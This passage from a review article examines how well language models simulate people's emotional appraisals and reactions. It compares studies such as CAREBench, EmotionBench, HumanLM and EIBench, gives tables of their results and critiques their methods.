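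Those rankings may reflect the quality of the explanations more than the quality of the predicted emotions. In all 30 events, the judges' overall preference matched their verdict on the reasoning, and in 27 it matched their verdict on the predicted emotion. A prompt that makes the model reason about a person's goals will naturally produce an explanation that people find more faithful than a prompt that requires no reasoning.

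A field study by the same team avoids this problem. Over 14 days and 1,093 sessions, 19 people told a support chatbot about events in their lives and rated their own feelings before seeing any estimate. On a 9-point scale of pleasantness, the model's estimates were off by an average of 1.196 points with appraisal steps and 1.334 without them, so the steps removed about a tenth of the error. The correlation with people's own ratings was 0.669 with the steps and 0.640 without them. A simple word-counting method did much worse, with an error of 1.679, so most of the accuracy came from the language model and only a little from the theory.

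The study also allows a rough check of how well the system estimated changes in feelings, which matters more for counterfactuals. After each conversation, the system estimated the person's feelings again, this time with the transcript, and participants rated themselves again. The system's estimates of arousal, meaning how activated or calm a person feels, were on average 0.13 points too low before the conversation and 1.10 too low after it, so its error in the change was −0.97. Participants' own arousal ratings rose by 0.33 on average, so the system's estimates must have fallen by about 0.6, the wrong direction. Its estimates of pleasantness rose by only about 0.2, while participants' ratings rose by 0.5.

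All of this is still recognition, because the system read each participant's own account. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Belay, Ameer and colleagues, 2026) also tests recognition. Five models labelled the emotions in short texts in 11 languages, then rated each emotion's strength from 0 to 3. The plain prompt was to think step by step. The appraisal prompt was to consider whether the event mattered, whether it helped or harmed, who caused it and whether the person could change it. A third prompt was to estimate bodily arousal before looking at the context. It followed Schachter and Singer's two-factor theory, which holds that an emotion is bodily arousal plus the label a person gives it.

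The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that the model found.

| Model | Which emotions: plain | Two-factor | Appraisal | How strong: plain | Two-factor | Appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.5 | 57.7 | 59.5 | 40.6 | 41.9 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.2 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 39.6 | 39.0 |
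| Mistral-123B | 40.0 | 47.6 | 51.9 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 58.4 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.5 | 58.1 | 62.2 | 38.0 | 41.3 | 39.0 |

All five models named emotions better with the appraisal prompt than with the plain one, but for three of them the gain was under one point. Gemma's 28-point gain probably has little to do with understanding emotion. With the plain prompt, it scored 49.6 in Amharic and 21.2 in English, which suggests another problem, such as the form of its answers. Almost any structured prompt might have fixed that, and the two-factor prompt raised Gemma's score by nearly as much. Belay and colleagues ran no significance tests.

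The appraisal prompt did worse than the plain prompt on the strength of emotions in three models and barely better in a fourth. In the field study, eight of the 19 participants similarly complained that the chatbot got the kind of feeling right but its strength wrong. One said that she was only venting and wasn't actually mad. Asking about blame and control helps a model distinguish anger from guilt, but a researcher comparing replies A and B mostly wants to know whether Anna's anger falls from 6 to 4 or only to 5.

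Appraisal prompts improved all five models' judgments of depression severity in Reddit posts by 1.5 to 4.8 points over the plain prompt. The two-factor prompt was consistently best for detecting stress. But in CAREBench, another set of tests, adding a model's own appraisal reasoning could worsen its predictions.

Giving a model a psychological theory does not always change how it replies. Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, used a scheme from cognitive behavioural therapy to split a user's message into trigger, thought, emotion and behaviour. From one message they extracted the thought "I'm a burden on other people", the emotions shame and sadness, and the behaviour of keeping things to oneself. They left the trigger blank because the user had mentioned none. They then gave three chatbots this analysis and definitions of three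 therapeutic techniques. Adding the definitions to an ordinary step-by-step prompt did not change how the chatbots replied. Making them draft one reply per technique and choose between the drafts shifted the replies by just over 1% on the team's own measure, and all three chatbots still mostly validated the user's feelings.

### Adding a critic

If a model's appraisals can be wrong, a second model might catch the mistakes. Hong, Sun and Chen (2025), in *Third-Person Appraisal Agent*, set this up with two small models, a generator and an evaluator:

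1. The generator reads a line of dialogue and up to four lines before it. It writes how the line fits the speaker's goals and expectations, then picks one of six labels: happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited or frustrated.
2. The evaluator compares the label with the correct one and gives 0 for a match and −1 for a miss. It gives a second score, also 0 or −1, for whether the appraisal is about as pleasant and as aroused in tone as the emotion should be.
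3. After a miss, the generator considers why its label didn't fit, imagines a different emotion that would suit the speaker's aims better, and tries again, up to five times.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the generator on all these attempts. Afterward the generator works alone.

In one example, a clerk offers to fetch his supervisor and a woman answers, "I would appreciate that. Yeah." The generator first labels her neutral because she is polite. On its second attempt, it starts from the hypothesis that she is frustrated, infers that she has probably put up with the bureaucracy for a while, and changes the label.

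Hong and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning, although the event stays the same and only the guess about the woman's emotion changes. They also depart from Lazarus's usage by using "secondary appraisal" to mean correcting a wrong label and "reappraisal" to mean training the generator.

The trained generator labelled 54.57% of 700 test lines correctly, compared with 48.05% for the same model untrained and 51.45% after ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples. Without the instruction to appraise, accuracy fell to 49.86%. Removing either of the evaluator's two scores barely changed accuracy (54.29% and 54.14%, or two and three fewer correct lines). In a separate test, three rounds of retries raised the number of correct labels by nearly 30%, but some of that gain came from eliminating rejected labels. Random guessing among the five remaining labels, without repeats, would find the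 right one within three tries 60% of the time.

The method was built for recognition and tested only on that. It would be hard to apply to Anna's counterfactual reaction, because nobody has a correct label for how she would have felt after reply B. Only the evaluator's check that appraisal and emotion fit together needs no such label, so a researcher could use a similar check to reject a simulated Anna who is furious but blames nobody.

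### Keeping anger and trust as numbers

If a model judges Anna's anger afresh after each message, her anger may jump about for no reason over a longer conversation. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a simulator that carries two scores from 0 to 100 from turn to turn, one for anger or another negative emotion and one for trust. At each turn, the model receives a profile of the user, the conversation and the current scores. It writes a brief explanation, the change in each score, the user's next message and a decision on whether to stop. The program then updates the scores and gives them to the model at the next turn.

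The prompt limits how fast the scores can move. A generic gesture of sympathy moves a score by 1 or 2 points, a reply that addresses the user's concern by 3 to 5, and one that shifts the user's view by 6 to 8. Only rare events such as an open insult can move it by 10. The prompt also forbids accepting apologies or solutions too quickly. If Anna's anger starts at 70, reply A might lower it to 68 and reply B to 66, and even excellent replies would ordinarily need five turns to bring it down to 30. These limits prevent the model from simulating how some real people calm down after one good sentence.

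At the end of the conversation, a formula compares each score with three values set in advance for the scenario: the start, a realistic success and a clear failure. Suppose Anna starts with anger at 70 and trust at 40. Success is set at anger 30 and trust 70, and failure at anger 95 and trust 0. If she ends with anger at 50, she has moved halfway to success, which gives +0.5. If her trust has dropped to 30, she has moved a quarter of the way to failure, which gives −0.25. The conversation's score is the average of the two, +0.125.

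Appraisal theory plays a small part. It supplied one of the two distinctions that sort the 2,222 scenarios into types, namely whether the difficulty comes from the user's side or the chatbot's. The simulated user never has to state an appraisal.

Zhu and colleagues compared the simulator with people, but only on which chatbots they preferred. Human annotators played the user in the same scenarios, talked to two unnamed chatbots side by side and picked the better one, making 4,416 comparisons in all. The resulting ranking of 15 chatbots correlated at 0.82 with the ranking by a simulator running on Qwen3-Max and at 0.70 with one running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each simulator favoured its own model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second when it played the user itself and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. The annotators' favourite, Gemini-3.1-Pro, ranked fourth and fifth with the simulators, perhaps because people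 liked how often it suggested working things out together.

The ranking of chatbots can be good even if the simulated users react unrealistically, since a constant error in their anger would leave the ranking unchanged. The annotators were acting out a profile and weren't upset themselves, so their choices are a substitute for the reactions of real users in distress. It is therefore unclear why all 15 chatbots left the simulated users worse off when they had to refuse an unreasonable demand. The chatbots may be bad at refusing, or the simulated users may be harder to placate than people are.

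### Training on what real people wrote

Prompting relies on what the model has already learned about people. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, instead trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on responses that real people had written. The most obvious method, training the model to imitate each response word for word, did worst in their tests. The resulting model copied people's tone and emojis but often took the opposite side of the argument.

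HumanLM therefore learns to predict what lies behind a response. Wu and colleagues describe that along six dimensions:

- belief: what the person takes to be true
- goal: what the person wants to achieve
- value: what the person cares about in general
- stance: the position the person takes in this situation
- emotion: what the person feels, such as worry or outrage
- communication: how the person puts it, for example directly or with sarcasm

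HumanLM takes its belief and goal dimensions from a framework for modelling rational agents, value and stance from sociolinguistics and positioning theory, and communication from research on how people produce speech. Only the emotion dimension draws on appraisal theory, and it also draws on Robert Zajonc, who argued against Lazarus that people can feel something before they have evaluated it. HumanLM has no dimension for blame or control.

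Suppose a real comment on a wildfire expresses sympathy for the victims, disagreement with the government's policy and sarcasm. A simulated comment that expresses sympathy and support for the policy misses two of these states and adds a wrong one, making three errors. The goal of training is to reduce this total. A single score for the whole comment would not show which states the model got wrong, so in training the model also names the states on one dimension at a time, such as "disagrees with the policy" for stance. A judge, GPT-5-mini, compares several attempts with the person's real comment and scores each from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then favours the attempts with higher scores, both for the states and for whole responses. In use, the model reasons about the states before writing the response.

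The data cover about 26,000 people and 216,000 responses from six sources. In all but the chatbot conversations, the persona prompt is a summary of up to 20 of the person's earlier responses. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results from 0 to 100.

| Source | Size | HumanLM's score | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos | 10,900 people, 43,000 comments | 9.6 | 20.6% |
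| Amazon book reviews | 209 people, 40,000 reviews | 18.5 | 36.0% |
| Reddit opinions on personal problems | 4,600 people, 46,000 responses | 25.6 | 7.6% |
| Medium responses to political blogs | 5,300 people, 50,000 responses | 12.6 | 15.6% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 5 to 10 turns each | 6.1 | 4.3% |
| Enron business emails | 399 people, 5,200 threads | 6.7 | 13.7% |

HumanLM's average gain is 16.3%, but that is relative to very low scores, and HumanLM itself averages only 13.2 out of 100. Wu and colleagues don't estimate the noise ceiling, so it is unclear how low 13.2 is. The chatbot conversations matter most for simulating Anna, and HumanLM has both its lowest score and its smallest gain on them.

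Of the methods here, HumanLM was tested most directly as a simulation of particular people. In a study, 111 participants answered questions about their values and way of communicating, wrote a response to a Reddit post, and then compared it with responses that three models had written on their behalf. Participants judged HumanLM's response the closest in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the same base model without the training and 27.9% for a model trained only on scores for whole responses. They rated its similarity 6.5 out of 10 on average, and said it more often matched their stance and main reasons.

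A rating of 6.5 sounds far better than a score of 25.6 out of 100 for the same kind of post, which shows how much the result depends on who judges and how strictly. Both figures also concern responses to a single version of each post. Wu and colleagues did not change a post and check whether HumanLM's response changed as the person's did, so the study tests how well HumanLM predicts individuals but not its counterfactual reactions.

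## Do simulated appraisals and emotions match what people report?

Language models estimate quite well how pleasant or unpleasant people find an event. They are less reliable at estimating control and blame, and how much a reaction changes when the event changes. How well they match people also depends on who supplied the human ratings, because people who lived through an event often rate it differently from people who only read about it.

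### Two studies from 2023

Yongsatianchot and colleagues compared three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4) with 100 adults who had answered the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire. In each of its 18 stories, trouble appears, gets worse, and then ends well or badly. After each of these three phases, the reader rates feelings, appraisals and ways of coping. Nine stories describe losses, such as a close friend moving away, and nine describe conflict and criticism, such as the accusation against Anna. Perrez and Reicherts wrote the losses to be harder to control and less likely to improve by themselves than the conflicts and criticism, and the human readers saw them that way.

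The models reproduced many of the changes that people reported over the course of a story. All three gave more cheerful mood ratings after good endings than after bad ones, and GPT-4's ratings of control fell as the trouble grew, as people's did. But Yongsatianchot and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated conflicts, such as an accusation by colleagues, as no more controllable than losses, such as a friend's move to another city. Text-davinci-003 rated the two differently on control, though it gave every story the lowest possible rating for the chance of improving by itself. All three models rated the situations as less controllable and more unpleasant than people did.

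The way the questions were asked also mattered. GPT-4's ratings of control in the conflict stories fell from phase to phase when it answered the questions one at a time, but rose when it answered them in a batch. Yongsatianchot and colleagues tried eight arrangements, and none produced the human pattern for both control and the chance of improvement. They suspect that people go beyond the two- or three-sentence stories by remembering similar quarrels and thinking of things they could do.

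When ChatGPT and GPT-4 played a person with depression, their answers showed less control and more self-blame, as Perrez and Reicherts had predicted. They had also predicted that depressed people would do more to soothe themselves, for example by eating, drinking or telling themselves to calm down, but the models' answers showed less of this. The comparison included no ratings from people with depression, so it tested the models only against a theory.

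The other early study measured changes in mood. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, introduced EmotionBench, a collection of 428 situations from the psychological literature that provoke eight negative emotions, including anger, guilt and jealousy. The procedure has three steps:

1. The person or model fills in the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, which lists ten pleasant and ten unpleasant feelings. Each gets a rating from 1 to 5, so positive and negative mood each have a score from 10 to 50.
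2. The person or model reads a situation and imagines being its protagonist.
3. The person or model fills in the same list again.

People gave 1,266 responses, but they saw only about five situations of each of the 36 types, fewer than half of the 428 situations in total. The models responded to the same situations. In the table, the second number in each pair is the starting score plus the average change.

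| | Positive mood, before and after | Change | Negative mood, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 → 22.9 | −5.1 | 13.6 → 24.0 | +10.4 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 → 22.2 | −27.6 | 10.0 → 32.2 | +22.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.2 → 23.8 | −15.4 | 26.3 → 26.5 | +0.2 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 47.7 → 26.2 | −21.5 | 25.9 → 37.5 | +11.6 |

After the event, GPT-4's positive mood score was almost the same as people's, but it had fallen more than five times as far. GPT-3.5-Turbo's negative mood score ended within 3 points of people's but had not changed, while text-davinci-003's changed by nearly as much as people's but ended 13.5 points higher. Comparing only the ratings after the event would therefore lead to choosing the wrong model for estimating how the event affects mood.

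GPT-4's starting score probably explains much of its exaggerated change. The first prompt described no person or circumstances, and GPT-4 reported nearly the highest positive mood and the lowest negative mood on the scale. Few people usually feel like that. Comparing reply A with reply B doesn't involve this starting score, because both prompts contain an event. The exaggeration in EmotionBench is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 would have done on such a comparison.

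Huang and colleagues compared two versions of an event, but only with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They rewrote one situation of each type to be positive or neutral, for example by changing broken promises to one's children into kept ones. The model's positive mood score was 14.3 points higher for the rewritten versions, and its negative mood score was 10.4 points lower. Both differences are in the expected direction, but no people rated the rewritten versions, so we don't know whether human moods would change by similar amounts.

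In one situation, a shopper learns that an acquaintance paid far less for the same item. People felt worse, but Huang and colleagues report that the models' scores for negative feelings fell, except for GPT-4's, which started at the bottom of the scale and could not fall. The researchers conclude that models lack this kind of envy.

They also count it as a failure that GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to seven of eight longer questionnaires did not change significantly after it read a situation. But one item in the anger questionnaire, for example, is about occasionally being unable to control the urge to hit someone. This is a lasting tendency, so a person who has just imagined an argument with classmates might reasonably give the same answer as before. The result is hard to interpret without human answers for comparison.

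### Real events and the people who lived them

Both of those studies asked people to imagine events that somebody else had written. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United Kingdom and the United States. A chatbot asked each person questions and assembled the answers into a story, which the person could correct. The stories average about 95 words. Each person then described the reaction in stages, which together form a chain:

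- The **situation** is the story itself.
- The **reasoning** consists of written answers about how much the event mattered, whether it went as expected, how it helped or hurt, whether the person felt in control, and who or what was responsible.
- The **appraisals** are ratings from 1 to 5 of 22 statements, such as "This situation is under my control."
- The **emotions** are the strength of positive and negative feeling on seven-point scales, plus any number of labels from ten positive and ten negative groups.

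For 500 of the stories, five observers each read the story alone and went through the same stages, putting themselves in the writer's place. The models had the same task, with a prompt that began, "Imagine you are the person who wrote the following story."

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two small general models and two specialised models. PsyLLM was trained on synthetic counselling conversations, and EmoLLaMA on data for analysing emotions in text. In the table, lower errors and higher F1 scores are better. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged over stories.

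| | Appraisal error | Error in strength of positive feeling | Error in strength of negative feeling | F1, positive labels | F1, negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.389 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.615 | 0.564 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.213 | 0.237 | 0.490 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.210 | 0.251 | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.430 | 0.222 | 0.251 | 0.513 | 0.617 |
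| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.395 | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.450 | 0.601 |
| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.284 | 0.441 | 0.593 |
| EmoLLaMA | 0.443 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.224 | 0.532 |

Claude, GPT and PsyLLM came modestly closer to the writers' own appraisals than the human observers did. If errors are reported as fractions of the scale's full length, as is usual, Claude was typically off by 1.4 points on a five-point scale and the observers by 1.6. The observers' scores cover only half of the stories and measure each observer separately. The average of all five observers' ratings might well have been closer to the writers' appraisals than the models' ratings were.

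PsyLLM had the lowest appraisal error but was among the weaker models at naming emotions, so low appraisal error doesn't guarantee accurate emotion labels. The leading models also differed on particular appraisals, such as whether somebody else was responsible, where Claude's error was 0.393, GPT's was 0.451 and the observers' was 0.402.

When Sun and colleagues scored each story separately, observers beat every model at identifying positive emotions. The models were particularly weak on hope, which observers identified in 60% of the stories whose writers reported it, compared with 43% for Claude and 32% for GPT. When they instead pooled the labels from all stories before calculating F1, Claude slightly beat the observers (0.535 to 0.525), so the shortfall on positive emotions depends partly on the scoring method. Models could also label anger too rarely. Claude was right 89% of the time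 when it named anger or frustration, but it missed 44% of the cases.

The stories made the emotion tasks easier. One of the questions that shaped each story was how the situation had left the writer feeling, and many writers named their emotions outright. For example, a basketball fan whose team had lost wrote of feeling upset and frustrated. Identifying those emotions from the story takes reading comprehension more than simulation. The appraisals are a better test of simulation, because a writer who mentions frustration may still say nothing about control.

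For the written reasoning, two judges compared answers to 100 stories with what the writers had said. They found Claude's answers consistent with the writers' 57% of the time and human observers' answers 45% of the time. When asked to pick the best answer, they chose the observer's slightly more often than Claude's, although the judges picked the same answer only 22% of the time. One writer, a basketball fan, had explained that he had no control because he was watching from home. The observer wrote much the same, while Claude added that he felt "completely powerless and frustrated". In another story, a friend's 96-year-old mother had died after a long illness. The writer said the death had neither helped nor hurt. Claude's answer was close to this, but the observer assumed it must have hurt.

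### When does reasoning help?

Sun and colleagues next gave the models extra information along with the story. Adding the writer's own reasoning improved appraisal predictions for all six models. Claude's error fell by 0.019, GPT's by 0.022 and Llama's by 0.052. This is what one would hope, since the reasoning contains facts about the writer that the story leaves out. It helped most with responsibility, control and certainty, which the models had predicted least accurately.

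Reasoning the model wrote itself contains no such facts. When Sun and colleagues added that instead, appraisal error rose for Claude (by 0.017), GPT (0.011), Qwen (0.020) and PsyLLM (0.022), hardly changed for EmoLLaMA, and fell only for Llama. F1 for negative labels dropped for every model, most of all for GPT (by 0.103). Sun and colleagues noticed that the models tended to exaggerate feelings in their reasoning, as Claude did for the basketball fan. A model might, for example, describe its character as completely powerless and then have to rate how much control that character has.

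In the field study by Quan and colleagues, by contrast, appraisal steps reduced the error by about a tenth. The difference in procedure may explain the different results. Quan and colleagues had the model work through a structured series of steps toward one estimate, whereas Sun and colleagues inserted finished first-person explanations into a new prompt, where the model may have treated its own guesses as facts about the writer. A researcher who has a simulated Anna explain herself before giving ratings should check whether the explanation improves them.

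### Swapping in an observer's reasoning

The third experiment in *CAREBench* comes closest to directly testing appraisal counterfactuals. It measures whether a model's prediction changes in the right direction when only the interpretation of the story changes.

Suppose Anna had contributed the story of the accusation. She writes that she could have spoken to her colleagues at any time, and rates her control at 4. An observer writes that two people had turned on her and nothing she said would have helped, and rates her control at 2. Sun and colleagues look for such pairs, in which the writer and an observer are on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They show the model the story with Anna's reasoning, then with the observer's, and calculate two differences:

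change in the model's rating = f(s, r_observer) − f(s, r_writer)

difference between the people's ratings = a_observer − a_writer

Here f is the model's prediction, s the story, r the written reasoning and a the human rating. In the example, the human ratings differ by 2 − 4 = −2. If the model predicts 4 when given Anna's reasoning and 3 when given the observer's, its prediction changes by 3 − 4 = −1. Sun and colleagues correlate these two differences across many stories. They do the same for emotions, comparing the change in the model's predicted feelings with the difference between the feelings the writer and observer reported.

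For appraisals, Claude, GPT and Qwen showed moderate to strong correlations on most of the 22 statements. Llama and PsyLLM responded more weakly, and EmoLLaMA hardly responded. For the strength of feelings, every model except EmoLLaMA matched the human differences well, especially when the two accounts disagreed about whether the event was good or bad for the writer. For emotion labels, Claude, GPT and Qwen again responded best to changes in negative emotions, but all six models were weaker on positive ones.

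In the first experiment, Llama and PsyLLM named negative emotions better than human observers did, but their choice of labels responded much less to a changed interpretation than Claude's, GPT's or Qwen's. They may have learned which emotions usually go with an accusation without learning how those emotions depend on what the accusation means to the person. A researcher who chose PsyLLM for its low appraisal error might therefore get poor counterfactual reactions from it.

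A high correlation here does not show that a model gets the effect of an appraisal right. Sun and colleagues picked pairs on opposite sides of the midpoint, so a model whose predictions always move in the right direction will score well, even if they move much too far or not far enough. In the appraisal part, the reasoning sometimes nearly states the answer. Someone who writes "I had no control" will give control a low rating, and a model can do the same with little understanding of psychology.

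The human comparison also involves two people, so the observer's rating shows how the observer thought Anna felt. That may differ from how Anna would have felt if she had appraised the situation as the observer did. To measure how a different appraisal changes a person's feelings, researchers would have to randomly vary people's appraisals and then record how they felt.

### Predicting where people disagree

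Observers of the same story often gave different ratings, and in the last experiment Sun and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce this variation. They sampled each of the four smaller models repeatedly and compared the spread of its ratings with the spread among the five observers. They also tried adding written appraisal reasoning, personas made from demographic details and personality traits, or both.

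With repeated sampling alone, the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human ratings was about 1 point on the five-point scale for three of the four models and 1.2 for EmoLLaMA. Reasoning reduced the distance for all four, for example from 0.98 to 0.84 for Llama. Personas reduced it slightly for Qwen but increased it for Llama and PsyLLM.

The models predicted poorly which appraisals people would disagree about. Random guessing would identify the most disputed of the 22 statements in 4.5% of stories, and the best result was 8.6%. When Sun and colleagues ranked the statements by how much the ratings varied, the simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.28 at best. A simulated sample could therefore show wide agreement on whether Anna was to blame for the accusation when real readers would disagree. Sun and colleagues did not run this experiment on Claude or GPT.

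### Words, pictures and invented stories

Agreement is much higher when the material is simple and the models are compared with people's average ratings. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had five models rate words and photographs that large groups of people had already rated. On a standard list of English words, GPT-4o's average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with the human averages at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for pleasantness but 0.79 for arousal. Arousal had the lowest correlations of any scale, ranging from 0.59 to 0.81 across all models and sets of material.

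The support chatbot in Quan and colleagues' field study also misjudged arousal, estimating that people had calmed down when they reported the opposite. Text may carry less information about arousal. Most readers can tell that an accusation is unpleasant, but what Anna writes may not show whether she is tense and pacing or slumped in a chair.

The figures are similarly high for short invented stories. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) built stories from a template so that they could change one element at a time. In one, Amy is applying to two colleges. The story states which college she prefers, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which one accepts her. Each of these three elements has two versions, so each background story has eight combinations. From 20 backgrounds, Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,280 questions,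 some with a picture of Amy's face. The reader has to infer one missing element, such as her emotion, from the others.

A total of 567 people took part, with about 20 answering each question. When they inferred emotions in stories like Amy's, an individual agreed with the majority of the others 64% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was better than the typical person at inferring whether the character had felt in control (87% vs. 73%) and worse at inferring whether the character had felt safe (61% vs. 70%). Step-by-step reasoning raised the models' agreement by about 7 percentage points on average.

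Beating the typical person is easier than it sounds, because a model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that appraisal theory can be a poor substitute for human answers. In the stories about safety and surprise, the theory's emotion label matched the participants' majority choice only 41% of the time, while individual participants matched that choice 69% of the time. This matters for studies that use the theory as their answer key, such as Yeo and Jaidka's *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), which varied the outcomes and appraisals in short stories and compared models' answers with theoretical predictions. The models relied mainly on the outcome and whether it was fair, and little on who was accountable. That would be a serious fault in a simulation of Anna, whose anger or guilt depends largely on whom she blames. Testing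 people on the same stories would show whether they rely on accountability more than the models do.

*Emotionally Aligned?*, a 2025 study by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, argues that models miss fine differences between appraisals. It compared six models with 106 people on 11 stories about using computers. Seven stories aimed at familiar emotions such as joy, fear and shame. The other four aimed at anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, which are all unpleasant but differ in things like urgency and power. For the familiar emotions, the models' ratings of intensity accounted for 60% to 68% of the variation in the human ratings. For the other four, the figure ranged from 18% for Gemma 3 to 61% for GPT-4o. The models did even worse when they had to choose one of the four labels. GPT-4o's choices accounted for none of the variation in people's choices, while the much smaller Phi-4's choices accounted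 for 55%.

The drop in the intensity ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' errors were smaller for the four difficult emotions (0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for the familiar ones (0.08 to 0.09). The drop and the smaller errors could both occur if people's average ratings of the difficult emotions barely differed from story to story, which would leave little variation to account for. The label choices support the argument better, but they come from only four stories. Hota and colleagues recommend combining language models with an explicit computational model of appraisal, but they did not test this combination.

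### Is predicting a feeling the same as having the reaction?

In most of these experiments, the model's task is like that of a reader trying to work out how somebody else feels. Simulating Anna is a different task, because the model has to produce the reaction she would have. Whether this difference matters depends on what people know about themselves that readers don't.

Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, compared GPT-4's ratings with those of readers and of people describing their own experiences. They first gave GPT-4 200 invented stories, each written to convey one of 20 emotions. Its average ratings correlated with human readers' at 0.89 for anger and 0.94 for sadness. They then used 1,200 very short accounts of real events. The writers had rated their own appraisals, and five readers had each rated what they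 thought the writer's appraisals were. GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the writer on 20 of 21 appraisals. Tak and Gratch concluded that GPT-4 takes the viewpoint of an average observer.

Some of that difference, however, arises because the average of five readers contains less noise than the rating of a single author. If r is the agreement between two readers and m is GPT-4's agreement with the average of five, the usual formulas for measurement error give its expected agreement with one reader as roughly

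m · √((1 + 4r) / 5).

The table applies this to six appraisals. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The formula is strictly valid only for correlations, so the estimates are rough.

| Appraisal | GPT-4 and average reader | GPT-4 and one reader (estimate) | GPT-4 and author | Average reader and author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.911 | 0.81 | 0.803 | 0.813 |
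| Own responsibility | 0.784 | 0.64 | 0.655 | 0.684 |
| Others' responsibility | 0.750 | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.601 |
| Own control | 0.575 | 0.42 | 0.425 | 0.481 |
| Relevance to goals | 0.665 | 0.47 | 0.427 | 0.474 |
| Effort | 0.720 | 0.50 | 0.478 | 0.441 |

After this correction, GPT-4 agrees with the author about as well as with a single reader, and the two figures are within 0.1 of each other on all 21 appraisals. GPT-4 also predicts authors nearly as well as the average reader does. The data therefore show that GPT-4 is a good reader, but they give little reason to think it understands observers better than it understands the people who had the experience.

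*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) cites earlier findings that speakers' reports of their own emotions agree less with observers' ratings than observers agree with one another. It also reports that models trained on observers' labels do worse when the target is the speaker's own report. These models have learned how emotions look from outside, so a simulated Anna trained on other people's guesses about her would also do worse at predicting what she says she feels.

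Changing "she" to "you" in the prompt affects a model's answers. According to *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), models rate the same unpleasant scenarios as less effortful and aversive when they judge someone else's experience. But changing the pronoun gives the model no more information about Anna. If she takes the accusation badly because a previous employer dismissed her over a similar complaint, the model can take that into account only if the prompt mentions it.

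Tak and Gratch connect this with an old dispute over whether appraisal theory describes how emotions arise, the folk psychology people use to explain each other's emotions, or both. A model trained on text could learn the folk psychology very well. In their first study, a classifier that used ten appraisals identified a story's intended emotion 46% of the time from human ratings and 95% of the time from GPT-4's. Part of the gap arises because GPT-4 rated each story eight times with little variation, while the human ratings came from many people.

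Even with identical information, the two tasks call for different answers. Suppose that among people who match Anna's persona prompt, anger at the accusation averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2. An observer who wants the smallest typical error should answer 6 every time. A set of simulated people should vary as the real ones do, with some answering 3 and others 9. If each simulated answer is an independent draw from the correct distribution, the typical errors (root mean square) are

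observer who always answers 6: 2

realistic simulated person: √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8.

The realistic simulation has the larger error because its answer varies independently of the real person's. Error measures like the one in *CAREBench* therefore favour a model that gives a sensible middle answer over one that reacts like an individual. They may also have favoured the models over the human observers, whose answers reflected their individual quirks.

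For some purposes, a researcher only needs a model that predicts reactions well as an observer. For example, the average difference between reactions to reply A and reply B can be calculated from accurate predictions of the average reaction to each, without simulating anyone in particular. Simulating a user is harder, because the model must also predict how the user's feelings will show in their behaviour. Anna may be furious and type "ok, thanks", and a model that correctly rates her anger at 8 could still generate three angry paragraphs as her reply.

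## Do simulated people differ from one another as real people do?

Simulated people usually differ from one another less than real people do, and their differences depend too much on group labels such as party or age. If a hundred real accountants heard the accusation against Anna, some would be furious, some would shrug, and a few would quietly agree with it. The reactions of a hundred simulated accountants would probably cluster around one response. Giving the model a lot of information about each person restores some of the variety, but the model still doesn't reliably predict who will be furious.

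### Is one case of anger like another?

*Too Categorical to be Human* tests whether language models preserve the variety within an emotion. For example, anger at an accusation involves somebody to blame and perhaps something to be done about it, while anger at a cancelled train may involve neither. For the test, researchers at Pennsylvania State University assembled 270 everyday scenarios for the 15 emotions that Smith and Ellsworth studied in 1985. Each scenario begins "Imagine that you recently" and ends by naming the emotion. Participants then use 11-point scales to answer 17 appraisal questions from the 1985 study, on topics such as pleasantness, control, responsibility and fairness.

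The team recruited 72 Americans and kept the 41 whose answers passed its quality checks, which left about 3.7 ratings per scenario. It averaged these, and put the same questions to eight models. Each scenario then becomes a point in a space with 17 dimensions, and the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud. The team measured two things with the Wasserstein distance, this time between clouds of points:

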